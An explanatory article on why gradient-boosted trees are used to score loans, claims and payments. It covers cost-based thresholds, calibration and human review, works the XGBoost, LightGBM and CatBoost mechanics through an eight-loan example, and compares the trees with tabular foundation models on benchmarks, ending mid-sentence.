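# Gradient-boosted trees in business decisions: why they are the default, how they are explained, and whether explanations help people catch errors

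## Tables, scores and the people who act on them

Gradient-boosted trees are machine-learning models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to reduce the error left by the trees before it. Banks, insurers, payment companies and retailers have long used them by default to score loan applications, claims, card payments and customers. Firms favour them partly for their accuracy and partly in the belief that people can follow what the models do, since software can split each prediction into contributions from inputs such as an applicant's debts and income. In 2025 and 2026, tabular foundation models overtook boosted trees in accuracy on standard benchmarks, though many firms still try boosted trees first. These newer models are neural networks pretrained on many tables, and they make predictions on a new table by using its labelled rows as context.

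### From a table to a score

Tabular data have one row per case and one column per recorded fact, or feature. A lender's table of past loans also has a column for the outcome, which is called the label. Eight invented loans illustrate this structure. The debt-to-income ratio is the share of a borrower's income that goes to debt payments.

| Loan | Debt-to-income ratio | Time in job | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
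| A | High | Short | Defaulted |
| B | High | Short | Defaulted |
| C | High | Short | Repaid |
| D | High | Long | Defaulted |
| E | Low | Short | Repaid |
| F | Low | Long | Defaulted |
| G | Low | Long | Repaid |
| H | Low | Long | Repaid |

Three of the four borrowers with a high ratio defaulted, against one of the four with a low ratio. Time in job looks useless by itself, because two of the four borrowers with a long time in the job defaulted, as did two of the four with a short time. Among borrowers with similar ratios, though, those with a long time in the job did slightly worse. D, the only high-ratio borrower with a long time in the job, defaulted, while one of the three with a short time repaid. Among low-ratio borrowers, one of the three with a long time in the job, F, defaulted, while E, the only one with a short time, repaid. With only eight rows, this pattern is probably noise,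 but nothing in the table indicates that.

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to a class, usually by giving each class a probability. The number it gives a case is called the score. A simple classifier for this table would give each new applicant the default rate among past borrowers with the same debt-to-income ratio, which is 0.75 for high and 0.25 for low. These scores can also be written as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which turns 0.75 into about 1.10, 0.25 into about −1.10 and 0.5 into 0. Boosted trees add up their outputs as log-odds because a sum can be any size, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

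A more complex classifier could use both features and give each of the four combinations its own default rate. Its scores would be closer to the eight known outcomes, but it would also give the next applicant with a high ratio and a long time in the job a default probability of 1, based only on loan D. This is why developers split their labelled rows into training data, which they use to fit the model, and test data, which they hold back to measure how well it predicts new cases. They can choose the test rows at random, take them from a later period (a temporal split), or take them from borrowers who do not appear in the training data (a grouped split). For a lender who wants to know how the model will perform on next year's applicants, a later period is a better test than a random sample.

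### Calibration, thresholds and two kinds of error

A score can rank cases well without being an accurate probability. Scores are calibrated when they match the observed frequencies, so that about one in five applicants with a score of 0.2 defaults. Squaring every score keeps the ranking but ruins the calibration, since 0.75 becomes 0.56 and 0.25 becomes 0.06. Calibrated scores aren't necessarily useful either. Giving all eight borrowers in this table a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the lender decide whom to refuse.

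To act on a score, a firm needs a threshold, the value above which it treats a case as positive. The positive class here is default, the event the lender is looking for. A false positive is then a refusal of somebody who would have repaid, and it costs the lender the profit on a good loan. A false negative is a loan to somebody who defaults, and it costs much of the money lent. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), following the computer scientist Charles Elkan, derives the threshold by comparing the two expected costs. If the probability of default is p, refusing costs C_FP × (1−p) on average and lending costs C_FN × p, where C_FP and C_FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. The lender should refuse when refusing is the cheaper of the two:

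$$C_{FP}(1-p) < C_{FN}\,p \quad\text{or, rearranged,}\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

With equal costs, the threshold for refusing a loan is 0.5. If a default costs twice as much as a lost good customer, the threshold falls to one third, and the plain classifier still refuses high-ratio applicants and lends to the rest. At four to one, the threshold falls to 0.2, so the classifier also refuses the low-ratio applicants, whose risk is 0.25. Counting through the table gives the same answer. Refusing all eight borrowers loses four good customers, a cost of four units, while lending to the low-ratio half costs five, four for F's default and one for turning away C. Raising the relative cost of a default from two to four therefore cuts the share of applicants who get loans from half to none, with no change to the model.

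The same rule raises the threshold when false positives are more costly than false negatives. In an example from the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), they are four times as costly, and the threshold is 0.8. When costs differ from case to case, so does the threshold. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) repeats an example from card payments, where it can be rational to refuse a large transaction that is most likely legitimate. If a wrongful refusal costs 100 and a fraud costs 900, the threshold is 0.1, so the firm should refuse a payment with a 15 per cent chance of being fraudulent.

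All of this assumes that the score is a real probability. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the cost-based threshold needs calibrated estimates, and that scores that only rank cases are not enough. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the practical gain from calibration is that a firm knows where to move the threshold when its costs or the share of positive cases change. A firm that never moves its threshold only needs scores that are accurate at that threshold and fall on the correct side of it everywhere else. A firm can also avoid the formula by trying many thresholds on held-back data and keeping the one with the lowest total cost.

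*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that with a calibrated score, the cost-based threshold is the best rule among those that use only the score. Someone who has seen a letter from the applicant's new employer has information that the score may not reflect, and could in principle make better decisions than the threshold rule. Most of the case for having a person work alongside a classifier depends on that possibility.

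### Three arrangements of score and person

In the simplest arrangement, the score alone decides. Stripe, a payments company, gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 99 and by default blocks those that score 75 or more, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. Stripe's *How we built it* says the decision takes under 100 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to review each payment. It also says that roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that 0.1 per cent of legitimate payments are wrongly blocked. A million payments would therefore include about 1,000 frauds and lead to about 1,000 wrongful blocks. Even if the system caught every fraud, around half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

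Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* defines the risk score as the probability that a payment leads to a fraudulent dispute or an early fraud warning. If the threshold of 75 means 75 per cent, the threshold formula implies that blocking a good payment is three times as bad as letting a fraudulent one through. A shop with thin margins and expensive goods would probably want a ratio closer to the reverse. Stripe is replacing the fixed-score rule with settings that range from "Maximize protection" to "Maximize revenue" and use separate models. Before a merchant switches, Stripe shows a projection based on the merchant's last four months of payments.

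Upstart, an American lending platform, said in 2026 that more than 90 per cent of its loans were fully automated, with no human intervention on its side.

The second arrangement uses the score to select cases for a reviewer, the person who sees the score and makes or confirms the decision. Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* describes how this usually works. Low scores pass, high scores are declined automatically, and those in between go to a queue. In Stripe's product, scores from 65 to 74 count as elevated risk, and merchants on some plans can send those payments to review. The payments go through by default, so the reviewer sees a charge that the card network has already approved and that stands unless the reviewer acts. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticizes ordinary cost-sensitive methods for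 assigning a class to every case, with no option to abstain when the prediction is uncertain. A queue provides that option. It also gives the reviewer a skewed sample, because the easy cases have been removed and the score is least useful on those that remain.

In the third arrangement, the score is advice and a person decides every case. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a finance example in which a model predicted loan repayment and loan officers received a list of how much each feature had mattered to the prediction. The officer has the file, may have met the applicant, and can disagree with the score.

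Whether the officer ever disagrees with the model matters legally. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats a decision as solely automated when it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Under its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), someone must review every decision about a person before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and take the relevant data into account. Occasional spot checks do not count. In one example, the ICO classes a bank's decisions as automated because its system raises credit limits and a human looks at a case only if the customer objects. An HR manager who reviews the clocking-in records before issuing a lateness warning meets the standard. A loan officer who accepts every score without scrutiny does not, and has turned the third arrangement into the first.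 Researchers call this habit of accepting the model's advice even when it is wrong over-reliance.

Firms mix these arrangements. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), summarised in Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, 55 per cent of AI uses in UK financial services involved some degree of automated decision-making. None of the three arrangements depends on the kind of model behind the score, which can come from a boosted-tree ensemble, a neural network or a points table drawn up by hand.

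### Who wants an explanation, and what for

In *Managing explanations* (2025), the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors, defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human. The definition does not specify which human, but what makes an explanation good depends on who receives it.

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. The data scientists among them mostly talked about debugging, such as working out why a model does badly on certain inputs or whether five features might work as well as sixty. Some also wanted to know whether drift in the incoming data involved features that affected the predictions.

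Validators are the risk and legal staff who must approve a model before a financial firm deploys it. They want evidence that the model is sound in general. Interviewees mentioned the tests in SR 11-7, then the US banking supervisors' guidance on model risk, and said their firms wanted to check whether a small change in an input could cause an unexpectedly large change in the score. Outside pressure for such evidence is growing. The FCA published examples of good and poor AI practice on 19 October 2026, with governance and accountability among its three areas of focus, and LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) predicts that supervisors will look harder at how firms use AI.

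It would help a reviewer deciding a case to have some sign of whether to trust its score, such as a wrong feature value or heavy weight on something the reviewer knows is irrelevant to that case. Customers who are refused want to know why, so that they can correct an error, complain, or do better next time. One company in the interviews needed reasons for its underwriting decisions to give to customers, and another needed them to answer complaints. Firms usually give these reasons as reason codes, which are short statements of why a case received its score.

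One explanation may not serve all four. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), a catalogue of what people need from interpretable models, lists justifying an action that a model influenced separately from detecting mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour. These needs can conflict. A simple reason for refusing loan C's borrower, such as "high debt-to-income ratio", is accurate about the plain classifier and adequate for a letter, but it would not have helped anyone notice that this borrower was going to repay.

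At the time of the interviews, most explanations went to engineers, who used them to check models before release, and few reached the people whom the decisions affected. Feature importance was the most common technique, usually in the form of Shapley values, which credit each feature with its average marginal contribution to a prediction. Where loan officers did receive explanations, the firm judged the method by "completeness", a mathematical property which requires that the contributions add up to the prediction. This is a reasonable requirement, but it does not measure whether the loan officers made fewer mistakes.

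### The case for boosted trees, premise by premise

The gap between those two questions runs through the whole argument for boosted trees in business decisions. Benchmarks can test part of the argument and mathematics can settle another part, but only experiments with people can show whether reviewers catch more errors. Put in order, the premises are these:

1. Boosted trees predict more accurately than other models on business tables.
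2. Boosted trees are simple models, which the people who build and check them can understand.
3. Software can split each of their predictions exactly into contributions from individual features.
4. Those contributions tell a person why the model gave the score it gave.
5. A reviewer who sees the contributions will catch the model's mistakes.

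## How gradient boosting builds a classifier

Two of the five premises are that boosted trees are simple and that software can split their predictions exactly. Both depend on the model's arithmetic, which anyone can work through by hand with only eight loans.

### One decision tree

A decision tree sorts cases into groups with a series of yes-or-no tests and gives every case in a group the same number. Each test usually compares one feature with a cut-off, such as a debt-to-income ratio above 40 per cent. The groups at the end of the tests are the tree's leaves. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017), in *CatBoost*, write a tree with $J$ leaves as

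$$h(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{J} b_j\,\mathbb{1}\{x\in R_j\}$$

Here $R_j$ is the set of cases that reach leaf $j$, and $b_j$ is the number on that leaf. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for the leaf that case $x$ reaches and 0 for the others, so the sum is the number on the leaf that $x$ reaches. The plain classifier for the eight loans, which gives 0.75 for a high ratio and 0.25 for a low one, is a tree with one test and two leaves.

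There are far too many possible trees for software to compare them all, so it grows a tree one split at a time. The notes for Stanford's machine-learning course CS229 describe an algorithm that starts with all the training rows in one group. It tries the features and cut-offs, keeps the split with the largest gain, and repeats the search inside each of the two new groups. Gain is whatever measure of improvement the developer has chosen, and boosting uses its own. The search depends only on the order of a feature's values, so replacing income with its logarithm doesn't change the result. This is one reason trees suit business tables.

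Single trees don't predict very well. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, attributed this to the coarse steps of small trees and the instability of large ones. A large enough tree fitted to the eight loans would put loan D in its own leaf and predict certain default from that single case. Boosting keeps the trees small and adds hundreds of them together to make up for their coarseness.

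### A sum of trees

A boosted classifier gives everyone the same starting log-odds, $s_0$, and then adds the outputs of $K$ trees:

$$s(x)=s_0+\eta\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x),\qquad p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x)}}$$

The output $f_k(x)$ is the number on the leaf that the case reaches in tree $k$. The learning rate $\eta$ is a fraction that scales down every tree's output. The second formula turns the total back into a probability. The algorithm fits the trees in order and never revises an earlier one.

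Boosting already existed when Jerome Friedman, a Stanford statistician, published his 2001 paper, which added a general way to choose the next tree. For each training row, the negative gradient of the error gives the direction in which a small change in the score would reduce the error fastest. Changing those scores directly would improve predictions only for the training rows, so Friedman fitted a small tree to the directions. The tree applies the adjustment to new cases that reach the same leaves. The method works for any measure of error that has a derivative.

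For classifiers, the usual measure is the log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. If $y$ is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan, the loss on one row is

$$\ell=-\,y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)=\log(1+e^{s})-y\,s$$

A borrower who defaults after getting a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one who defaults after getting 0.1 adds 2.30. Differentiating the right-hand form twice with respect to $s$ gives two short expressions:

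$$g=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}=p-y,\qquad h=\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial s^2}=p(1-p)$$

The first derivative, $g$, is the predicted probability minus the outcome. It is negative for borrowers who defaulted, because raising their scores would reduce the loss. The second derivative, $h$, measures how quickly $g$ changes as the score moves. It is largest, at 0.25, when the predicted probability is 0.5, and close to zero when the probability is near 0 or 1.

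### Choosing the leaf numbers and the splits

XGBoost, an open-source package, uses both derivatives to build each tree. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, start from the approximate change in loss when a row's score moves by $w$, which is $gw+\tfrac12hw^2$. All the rows in a leaf move by the same amount, so their changes add up. If $G$ and $H$ are the sums of $g$ and $h$ over the leaf, the total to minimise is

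$$G\,w+\tfrac12(H+\lambda)\,w^2+\gamma$$

The setting $\lambda$ penalises large leaf numbers, and $\gamma$ is a fixed charge for having another leaf. As a function of $w$ this is a parabola, so the minimum is where the slope $G+(H+\lambda)w$ equals zero:

$$w^*=-\frac{G}{H+\lambda}$$

Putting $w^*$ back into the total gives $-\tfrac12 G^2/(H+\lambda)+\gamma$, the best value that leaf can reach. The gain of a split is the amount by which the total falls when one leaf becomes a left leaf and a right leaf. If $Q$ stands for a leaf's value of $G^2/(H+\lambda)$, then

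$$\text{gain}=\tfrac12\left(Q_{\text{left}}+Q_{\text{right}}-Q_{\text{unsplit}}\right)-\gamma$$

A split has a high gain if it separates rows whose scores should go up from rows whose scores should go down. If the gain is negative, the model is better without the split.

Little of this was new in 2016. For two classes, Friedman's 2001 method calculated each leaf number using the same ratio without $\lambda$, on a scale of half the log-odds, but chose splits using only the first derivatives. Chen and Guestrin credit the second-order method to an earlier paper by Friedman and colleagues, and describe their own changes to the objective as minor. Their main advance was speed. On a million rows of particle-physics data, XGBoost took 0.68 seconds per tree and the general-purpose library scikit-learn took 28.5, with almost identical accuracy.

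### The eight loans, worked through

Half of the eight borrowers defaulted, so the starting probability is 0.5 and the log-odds are 0. Each borrower who defaulted has $g=-0.5$, each who repaid has $g=+0.5$, and all eight have $h=0.25$. This example uses $\lambda=1$, $\gamma=0$, a learning rate of 1, and trees with only one split.

| Group | Loans | Defaults | G | H | Leaf number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
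| High debt-to-income ratio | 4 | 3 | −1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Low debt-to-income ratio | 4 | 1 | +1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Short time in job | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Long time in job | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Splitting on the debt-to-income ratio has a gain of ½ × (1/2 + 1/2 − 0) = 0.5. Splitting on time in the job has a gain of 0, because $G$ is 0 on both sides. The first tree therefore splits on the ratio. It moves the high-ratio borrowers to log-odds of +0.5 and the low-ratio borrowers to −0.5, or probabilities of 0.622 and 0.378.

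The actual default rates are 0.75 and 0.25, so the tree has moved the scores in the right direction but not far enough. Most of the shortfall comes from $\lambda$, since without it the leaf numbers would be +1 and −1 and the high-ratio probability would be 0.731. The rest comes from approximating the true loss curve with a parabola.

For the second tree, the algorithm recomputes $g$ and $h$ from the new probabilities. It splits on the ratio again, with a gain of 0.134, but time in the job now has a gain of 0.031. Once the model has partly accounted for debt, the slightly worse record of people with a long time in the job starts to show. For the third tree, the ratio's gain falls to 0.040 and the gain for time in the job rises to 0.071, so the tree splits on time in the job. It adds 0.195 to the log-odds of people who have held their jobs for a long time and subtracts 0.195 from everyone else's.

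After three trees, an applicant with a high ratio and a long time in the job has a default probability of 0.723, compared with 0.638 for someone with the same ratio and a short time in the job. That difference is probably noise. The algorithm picked it up because it is designed to fit each new tree to the remaining error.

XGBoost's default settings would have prevented this, because they require the values of $h$ in each leaf to add up to at least 1. The first split on the ratio just meets that minimum, since each side has four rows with $h = 0.25$. After that tree, the values for four rows add up to less than 1, so no further split is possible. The example leaves out this safeguard to show what happens without it.

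### Smaller steps and when to stop

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first tree makes the same split, but its leaf numbers shrink to a tenth of their size, +0.05 and −0.05, so the probabilities move only to 0.512 and 0.488. Ten such trees bring the high-ratio borrowers to 0.600, still short of what one full-sized step achieved. The benefit is that the trees fit most of the strong pattern first. More than twenty in a row split on the ratio before time in the job offers a larger gain, which leaves plenty of time to stop before the trees start fitting noise.

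Friedman measured the effect of the learning rate on simulated two-class data with 5,000 training rows. With a rate of 1, the log loss on separate validation data was lowest after 20 trees. With a rate of 0.125, the lowest loss was a quarter smaller but took 570 trees to reach. Friedman found similar results with other simulated targets and tree sizes, but could not explain why lower rates helped so much.

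Developers rarely pick the number of trees in advance. With early stopping, the software checks the model after each tree on validation data, which are labelled rows not used for fitting. According to LightGBM's *Parameters Tuning*, training ends when accuracy on those rows has not improved for a chosen number of rounds. Because the validation rows are used to choose the model, a fair test needs a third set of rows.

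The best number of trees also depends on the measure used to choose it. In Friedman's simulation with a learning rate of 1, log loss was lowest at tree 20, but the share of misclassified cases was lowest at tree 436. The extra trees made the probabilities too extreme but often left them on the correct side of 0.5. This may not matter to a firm that uses a threshold of 0.5, but a lender with a cost-based threshold of 0.2 needs accurate probabilities and should stop adding trees when log loss is lowest.

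Limiting the depth of the trees, meaning the number of tests between the start and a leaf, also guards against overfitting. Suppose the first tree could split the high-ratio borrowers again by time in the job, leaving D alone in a leaf. With $\lambda$ at 0, the extra split would have a gain of 0.167, and D's leaf would have a value of +2, which corresponds to a default probability of 0.88. With $\lambda$ at 1, the gain is −0.079, so the split isn't worth making. The penalty matters most in small leaves, because adding 1 to $H$ makes a much larger proportional difference when $H$ is 0.25 than when it is 500.

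Subsampling builds each tree from a random portion of the rows or columns, so that successive trees don't all fit the same noise in the data. Chen and Guestrin report that users found that sampling columns prevented overfitting even better than sampling rows. But in their own experiments, using half of the columns slightly hurt accuracy on particle-physics data and slightly improved the ranking of web-search results.

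### Missing values

Business tables have many missing values, and XGBoost can use them without anyone filling in the missing values first. Each split has a default direction for rows that lack the feature it uses. The algorithm computes the gain with all of those rows sent left and then with all of them sent right, and keeps the direction with the higher gain.

Suppose a ninth borrower defaulted and has no recorded debt-to-income ratio. If the starting probability stays at 0.5, the split's gain is 0.71 with this borrower in the high-ratio group and 0.27 with them in the low-ratio group. The tree therefore treats every applicant with a missing ratio as if the ratio were high. That may be sensible if people with heavy debts tend to leave the question blank. But it no longer makes sense if the lender redesigns its form and careful borrowers start skipping the question too, because the tree will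 keep treating missing ratios as high until somebody retrains it.

### What LightGBM and CatBoost changed

LightGBM, another open-source package, reduces the time spent searching for splits. A table with a million different incomes has almost a million possible cut-offs. According to LightGBM's *Features*, the software sorts values into a limited number of bins, adds up the derivatives in each bin to produce a histogram, and considers only the boundaries between bins as cut-offs. After a split, it builds the histogram for the smaller group and subtracts it from the parent's to get the other group's. In *LightGBM*, Ke and colleagues (2017) combined this approach with sampling rows according to the size of their gradients and merging columns that are rarely non-zero in the same row. The combination made training up to 20 times faster with almost the same accuracy. XGBoost has since made histograms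 its default too, with up to 256 bins per feature.

LightGBM also grows trees in a different order. XGBoost by default works level by level, splitting the groups nearest the start first. LightGBM always splits the leaf that offers the largest gain, anywhere in the tree. For the same number of leaves, this tends to fit the training data more closely, but it also produces deeper, lopsided trees that can overfit small tables. LightGBM's *Parameters Tuning* recommends using fewer leaves than a level-by-level tree of the same depth could have, such as 70 or 80 instead of 128 for a tree seven levels deep.

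Categories such as employers or postcodes have no natural order, so a cut-off can't divide them directly. Ten categories can be split into two groups in 511 ways. LightGBM sorts the categories by the ratio of $G$ to $H$ at each split, which leaves only nine places to cut. CatBoost, a package from the Russian technology company Yandex, instead replaces each category with a number based on the outcomes of other rows in that category.

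A simple way to turn a category into a number is to use its average outcome, pulled towards the overall average when the category has few rows. Prokhorenkova and colleagues show that this can cause serious target leakage, in which information about the answer gets into the inputs. Suppose all eight borrowers have different employers, and the pull counts as one extra row with an outcome of 0.5. Every borrower who defaulted then gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and every borrower who repaid gets 0.25. Because each row's number is calculated from its own outcome, a single split on this feature separates the training rows perfectly, even though the employer has no predictive value. New applicants with new employers all get 0.5, so the split puts them all on the same side.

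Leaving out each row's own outcome doesn't solve the problem. If all eight borrowers had the same employer, those who defaulted would get (3 + 0.5)/8 = 0.44 and those who repaid would get (4 + 0.5)/8 = 0.56, so a split would again separate them perfectly. CatBoost's solution is to put the rows in a random order and calculate each number from earlier rows only:

$$\hat{x}_k=\frac{\sum_{j\ \text{before}\ k,\ \text{same category}} y_j+a\,P}{\#\{j\ \text{before}\ k,\ \text{same category}\}+a}$$

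$P$ is the overall average and $a$ is the strength of the pull. If the eight borrowers all have different employers, none of them has an earlier colleague in the table, so they all get 0.5 and a tree can't split on that number. Rows near the start of the order get unreliable numbers, so CatBoost uses several random orders during training. For new applicants, it calculates the number from all the training rows.

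Boosting has a milder form of the same flaw, since each tree corrects errors on rows that were also used to train the earlier trees. In a simplified case with two features and two trees, Prokhorenkova and colleagues prove that the resulting bias shrinks in proportion to $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of rows, so it matters more on a table of a few hundred rows than on one with a million. Their remedy, ordered boosting, scores each row with a model trained only on the rows before it. This would require a separate model for every row, so CatBoost uses a version that needs less computation and also offers ordinary boosting.

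### Depth, interactions and the size of a fitted model

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A sum of one-split trees can't represent an interaction on the log-odds scale, because each tree uses only one feature. The model just adds a curve for the debt-to-income ratio to a curve for time in the job. A long time in the job therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the borrower's debt-to-income ratio, as it did in the three-tree model of the eight loans.

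Two tests in a row can produce a leaf that contains only borrowers with both a high ratio and a short time in the job. The number on that leaf applies to the combination, so time in the job can matter for heavily indebted borrowers and make no difference to the rest. A tree with $J$ leaves can combine at most $J-1$ features, as Friedman points out. A limit on depth is often stricter. XGBoost allows at most six tests in a row by default, so no leaf can depend on more than six features. Adding more trees doesn't increase the number of features a leaf can combine.

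The greedy search can still miss an interaction even when the trees are deep enough to represent it. Suppose borrowers default only if they have a high ratio and a short time in the job, or a low ratio and a long time, with equal numbers of all four combinations. Testing both features would predict every outcome, but neither has any gain as the first test. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* acknowledges that adding one split at a time fails in some edge cases. Real data is rarely so balanced, and an imbalance can give one of the features some gain as the first test.

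How much interactions between features matter depends on the data. Friedman predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from other chemical measurements and where the rocks came from. Two-leaf trees, which treat each feature separately, had 58 per cent of the error of a constant guess. Three-leaf trees reduced this to 48 per cent, and 21-leaf trees to 46 per cent. Allowing interactions barely helped when Friedman predicted the incomes of 9,409 shopping-mall customers from their questionnaire answers. Two-leaf trees had 60 per cent of the error of a constant guess, and 21-leaf trees had 59 per cent.

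Most fitted models are much larger than the income data would have needed. By default, LightGBM builds 100 trees with up to 31 leaves each, or up to 3,100 leaves in total. The settings for scikit-learn's histogram version on OpenML, a site for sharing machine-learning experiments, have the same limits. Friedman's larger garnet model had 500 trees with six leaves each, or 3,000 in total. In Chen and Guestrin's experiments, 500 trees with up to eight tests in a row could have had up to 128,000 leaves. Each applicant reaches only one leaf per tree, so a score from LightGBM's default model is a starting value plus 100 numbers, which is easy to add up with a calculator. But finding out how that score would change with a different income requires going back through all 100 trees.

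## Are boosted trees the most accurate models on business tables?

Boosted trees are no longer generally the most accurate models on business tables, although the evidence supported that claim until a few years ago. On benchmarks with randomly chosen test rows, the best tabular foundation models beat tuned boosted trees on most tables, with errors about 10% smaller. Older methods can still win on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on cases from customers, shops or countries absent from the training data, but the most accurate of them is often a neural network tuned for that table rather than boosted trees.

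### Why trees beat neural networks in 2022

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared three tree ensembles, including XGBoost, with four neural networks on 45 datasets. It tested about 400 combinations of settings on each dataset so that no model would lose for lack of tuning. The trees were ahead throughout the search. Their lead was smaller but remained on tables with only numbers, so categories such as job titles weren't the networks' main problem.

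The datasets were tidier than most business tables. In the main comparison, the training data had at most 10,000 rows, no missing values, two equally common classes and no category column with more than 20 values. A table of card payments, with one fraud per thousand rows and thousands of merchants, would fail most of these conditions. The measure for classifiers was accuracy, the share of cases assigned to the right class. Accuracy doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities are good enough to use with a cost-based threshold.

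The paper's more lasting contribution is its experiments on why the trees were more accurate. Grinsztajn and colleagues altered the datasets in ways that widened or narrowed the gap, and found three properties of tables that favour trees.

The first is that outcomes often change abruptly. A default rate might jump at the income where borrowers stop qualifying for a state benefit. A tree can represent a jump with one split, while neural networks tend to learn gradual curves. To test whether this mattered, the researchers smoothed the training labels, replacing each one with a weighted average of the labels of similar rows. Mild smoothing markedly reduced the accuracy of the trees but barely changed that of the networks, so the networks had probably not been learning the irregular detail that smoothing removed.

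Tables also contain many columns that don't help prediction. When the researchers removed up to half of the columns, starting with the least important, the accuracy of a boosted-tree model hardly changed. A model trained only on the removed columns did badly, so most of them were useless, not just duplicates of better ones. Boosted trees handle such columns well because they rarely split on a column that doesn't improve the fit. Simple neural networks handle them less well. Removing the useless columns narrowed their accuracy gap with the trees, and adding columns of random numbers widened it.

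The third property is that each column means something by itself. Suppose a lender puts the debt-to-income ratio $d$ and time in the job $t$ on the same scale, and then replaces them with two mixtures:

$$u=\frac{d+t}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{d-t}{\sqrt2}$$

This rotates the data by 45 degrees and loses no information, since $d=(u+v)/\sqrt2$. But the test $d>c$ becomes $u+v>\sqrt2\,c$, which involves both columns. A tree tests one column at a time, so it can only approximate that diagonal boundary with a staircase of many splits.

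When Grinsztajn and colleagues rotated their datasets at random, the ranking of the models reversed, putting the networks ahead of the trees. The accuracy of a ResNet, one of the simpler networks, didn't change. This helps explain why such networks have trouble with useless columns. A network that treats every rotation of the table alike doesn't favor the original columns, so it has to learn from the data which directions to ignore. The computer scientist Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that, in the worst case, the number of training rows such a method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of useless columns.

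All of these results concern networks trained from scratch on a single table. They don't rule out that a network could learn from other tables to expect abrupt changes and useless columns.

### How a tabular foundation model predicts

TabPFN, the model that established this approach, could handle about 1,000 rows when it appeared. Prior Labs, which sells the model, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that the latest version can handle a million. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026), a report from a rival, describes in detail how such a model is made.

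A program generates millions of artificial tables for pretraining. For each table, it draws a random graph of causes and effects and assigns the columns, including the one to predict, to points on the graph. It links the points with random functions from eight families, which include small neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. Finally, it adds the flaws of real data, such as noisy measurements, groups of correlated columns and missing values. If a small tree ensemble can't predict the outcome any better than a constant guess, the program discards the table and draws another.

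The network receives some rows of each table with their labels and has to predict the labels of the rest. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the log loss on the hidden labels, the same measure that boosted trees usually minimise. The difference is that the adjustment has to work across all the tables at once:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x,D)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of labelled rows, $x$ is a row with a hidden label $y$, and $q_\theta$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to that label. The average runs over all the artificial tables. The training schedule for the largest version of Kumo Tabular adds up to about 138 million such tables.

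No network could do better on this task than the following average, which statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,t)\,p(t\mid D)\,dt$$

Each $t$ is a process that could have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all these processes, giving more weight to those that fit the labelled rows and were common in pretraining. The network learns to approximate this average directly, without computing the integral.

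A much simpler case shows how pretraining affects a prediction. Suppose every pretraining table contained one group of borrowers, with a default rate equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After $k$ defaults among $n$ borrowers, the predicted probability that the next borrower defaults would be $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Loan D, which defaulted, is the only one of the eight loans with a high debt-to-income ratio and a long time in the job. Similar applicants would therefore get a default probability of 2/3, rather than the certain default that a large tree would predict. For the high-ratio group as a whole, three defaults among four borrowers would give 0.67 instead of 0.75. A developer using XGBoost can make predictions less extreme in this way by setting the penalty $\lambda$, while a foundation model learns to do so from small and noisy tables.

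With in-context learning, the finished model's weights stay fixed when a lender uses it. The lender supplies its past loans with their outcomes and the new applications, and the network returns probabilities in a single pass. In Kumo Tabular, one part of the network compares values within columns and within rows, then condenses each row into a list of numbers. A second part predicts the outcome of each application from the past loans, weighting them by a learned measure of relevance. The past loans take the place of the fitted trees, so the model needs them, or a stored summary of them, for every prediction.

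This design may avoid the weaknesses that Grinsztajn and colleagues found. The artificial tables include outcomes generated by trees, which trains the network on abrupt changes, and some outcomes depend on only a few columns. The network also converts values into internal codes near the start, and Grinsztajn and colleagues noted that such a step removes rotation invariance.

### Standings on randomly split tables

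The most widely cited comparison of these models is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard based on 51 datasets. The researchers started with 1,053 datasets from earlier research and rejected duplicates, artificial tasks, tables with data leaks and tables for which a random split would be wrong. Only 12 datasets from the earlier benchmark by Grinsztajn and colleagues met the criteria, as did only 13 of the 196 that McElfresh and colleagues used in 2023 to study when neural networks beat boosted trees.

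TabArena ranks models by Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each pair of models plays a match on every split of every dataset, and the one with the smaller error wins. The ratings are the numbers that best account for all the results, on the assumption that model A beats model B with probability

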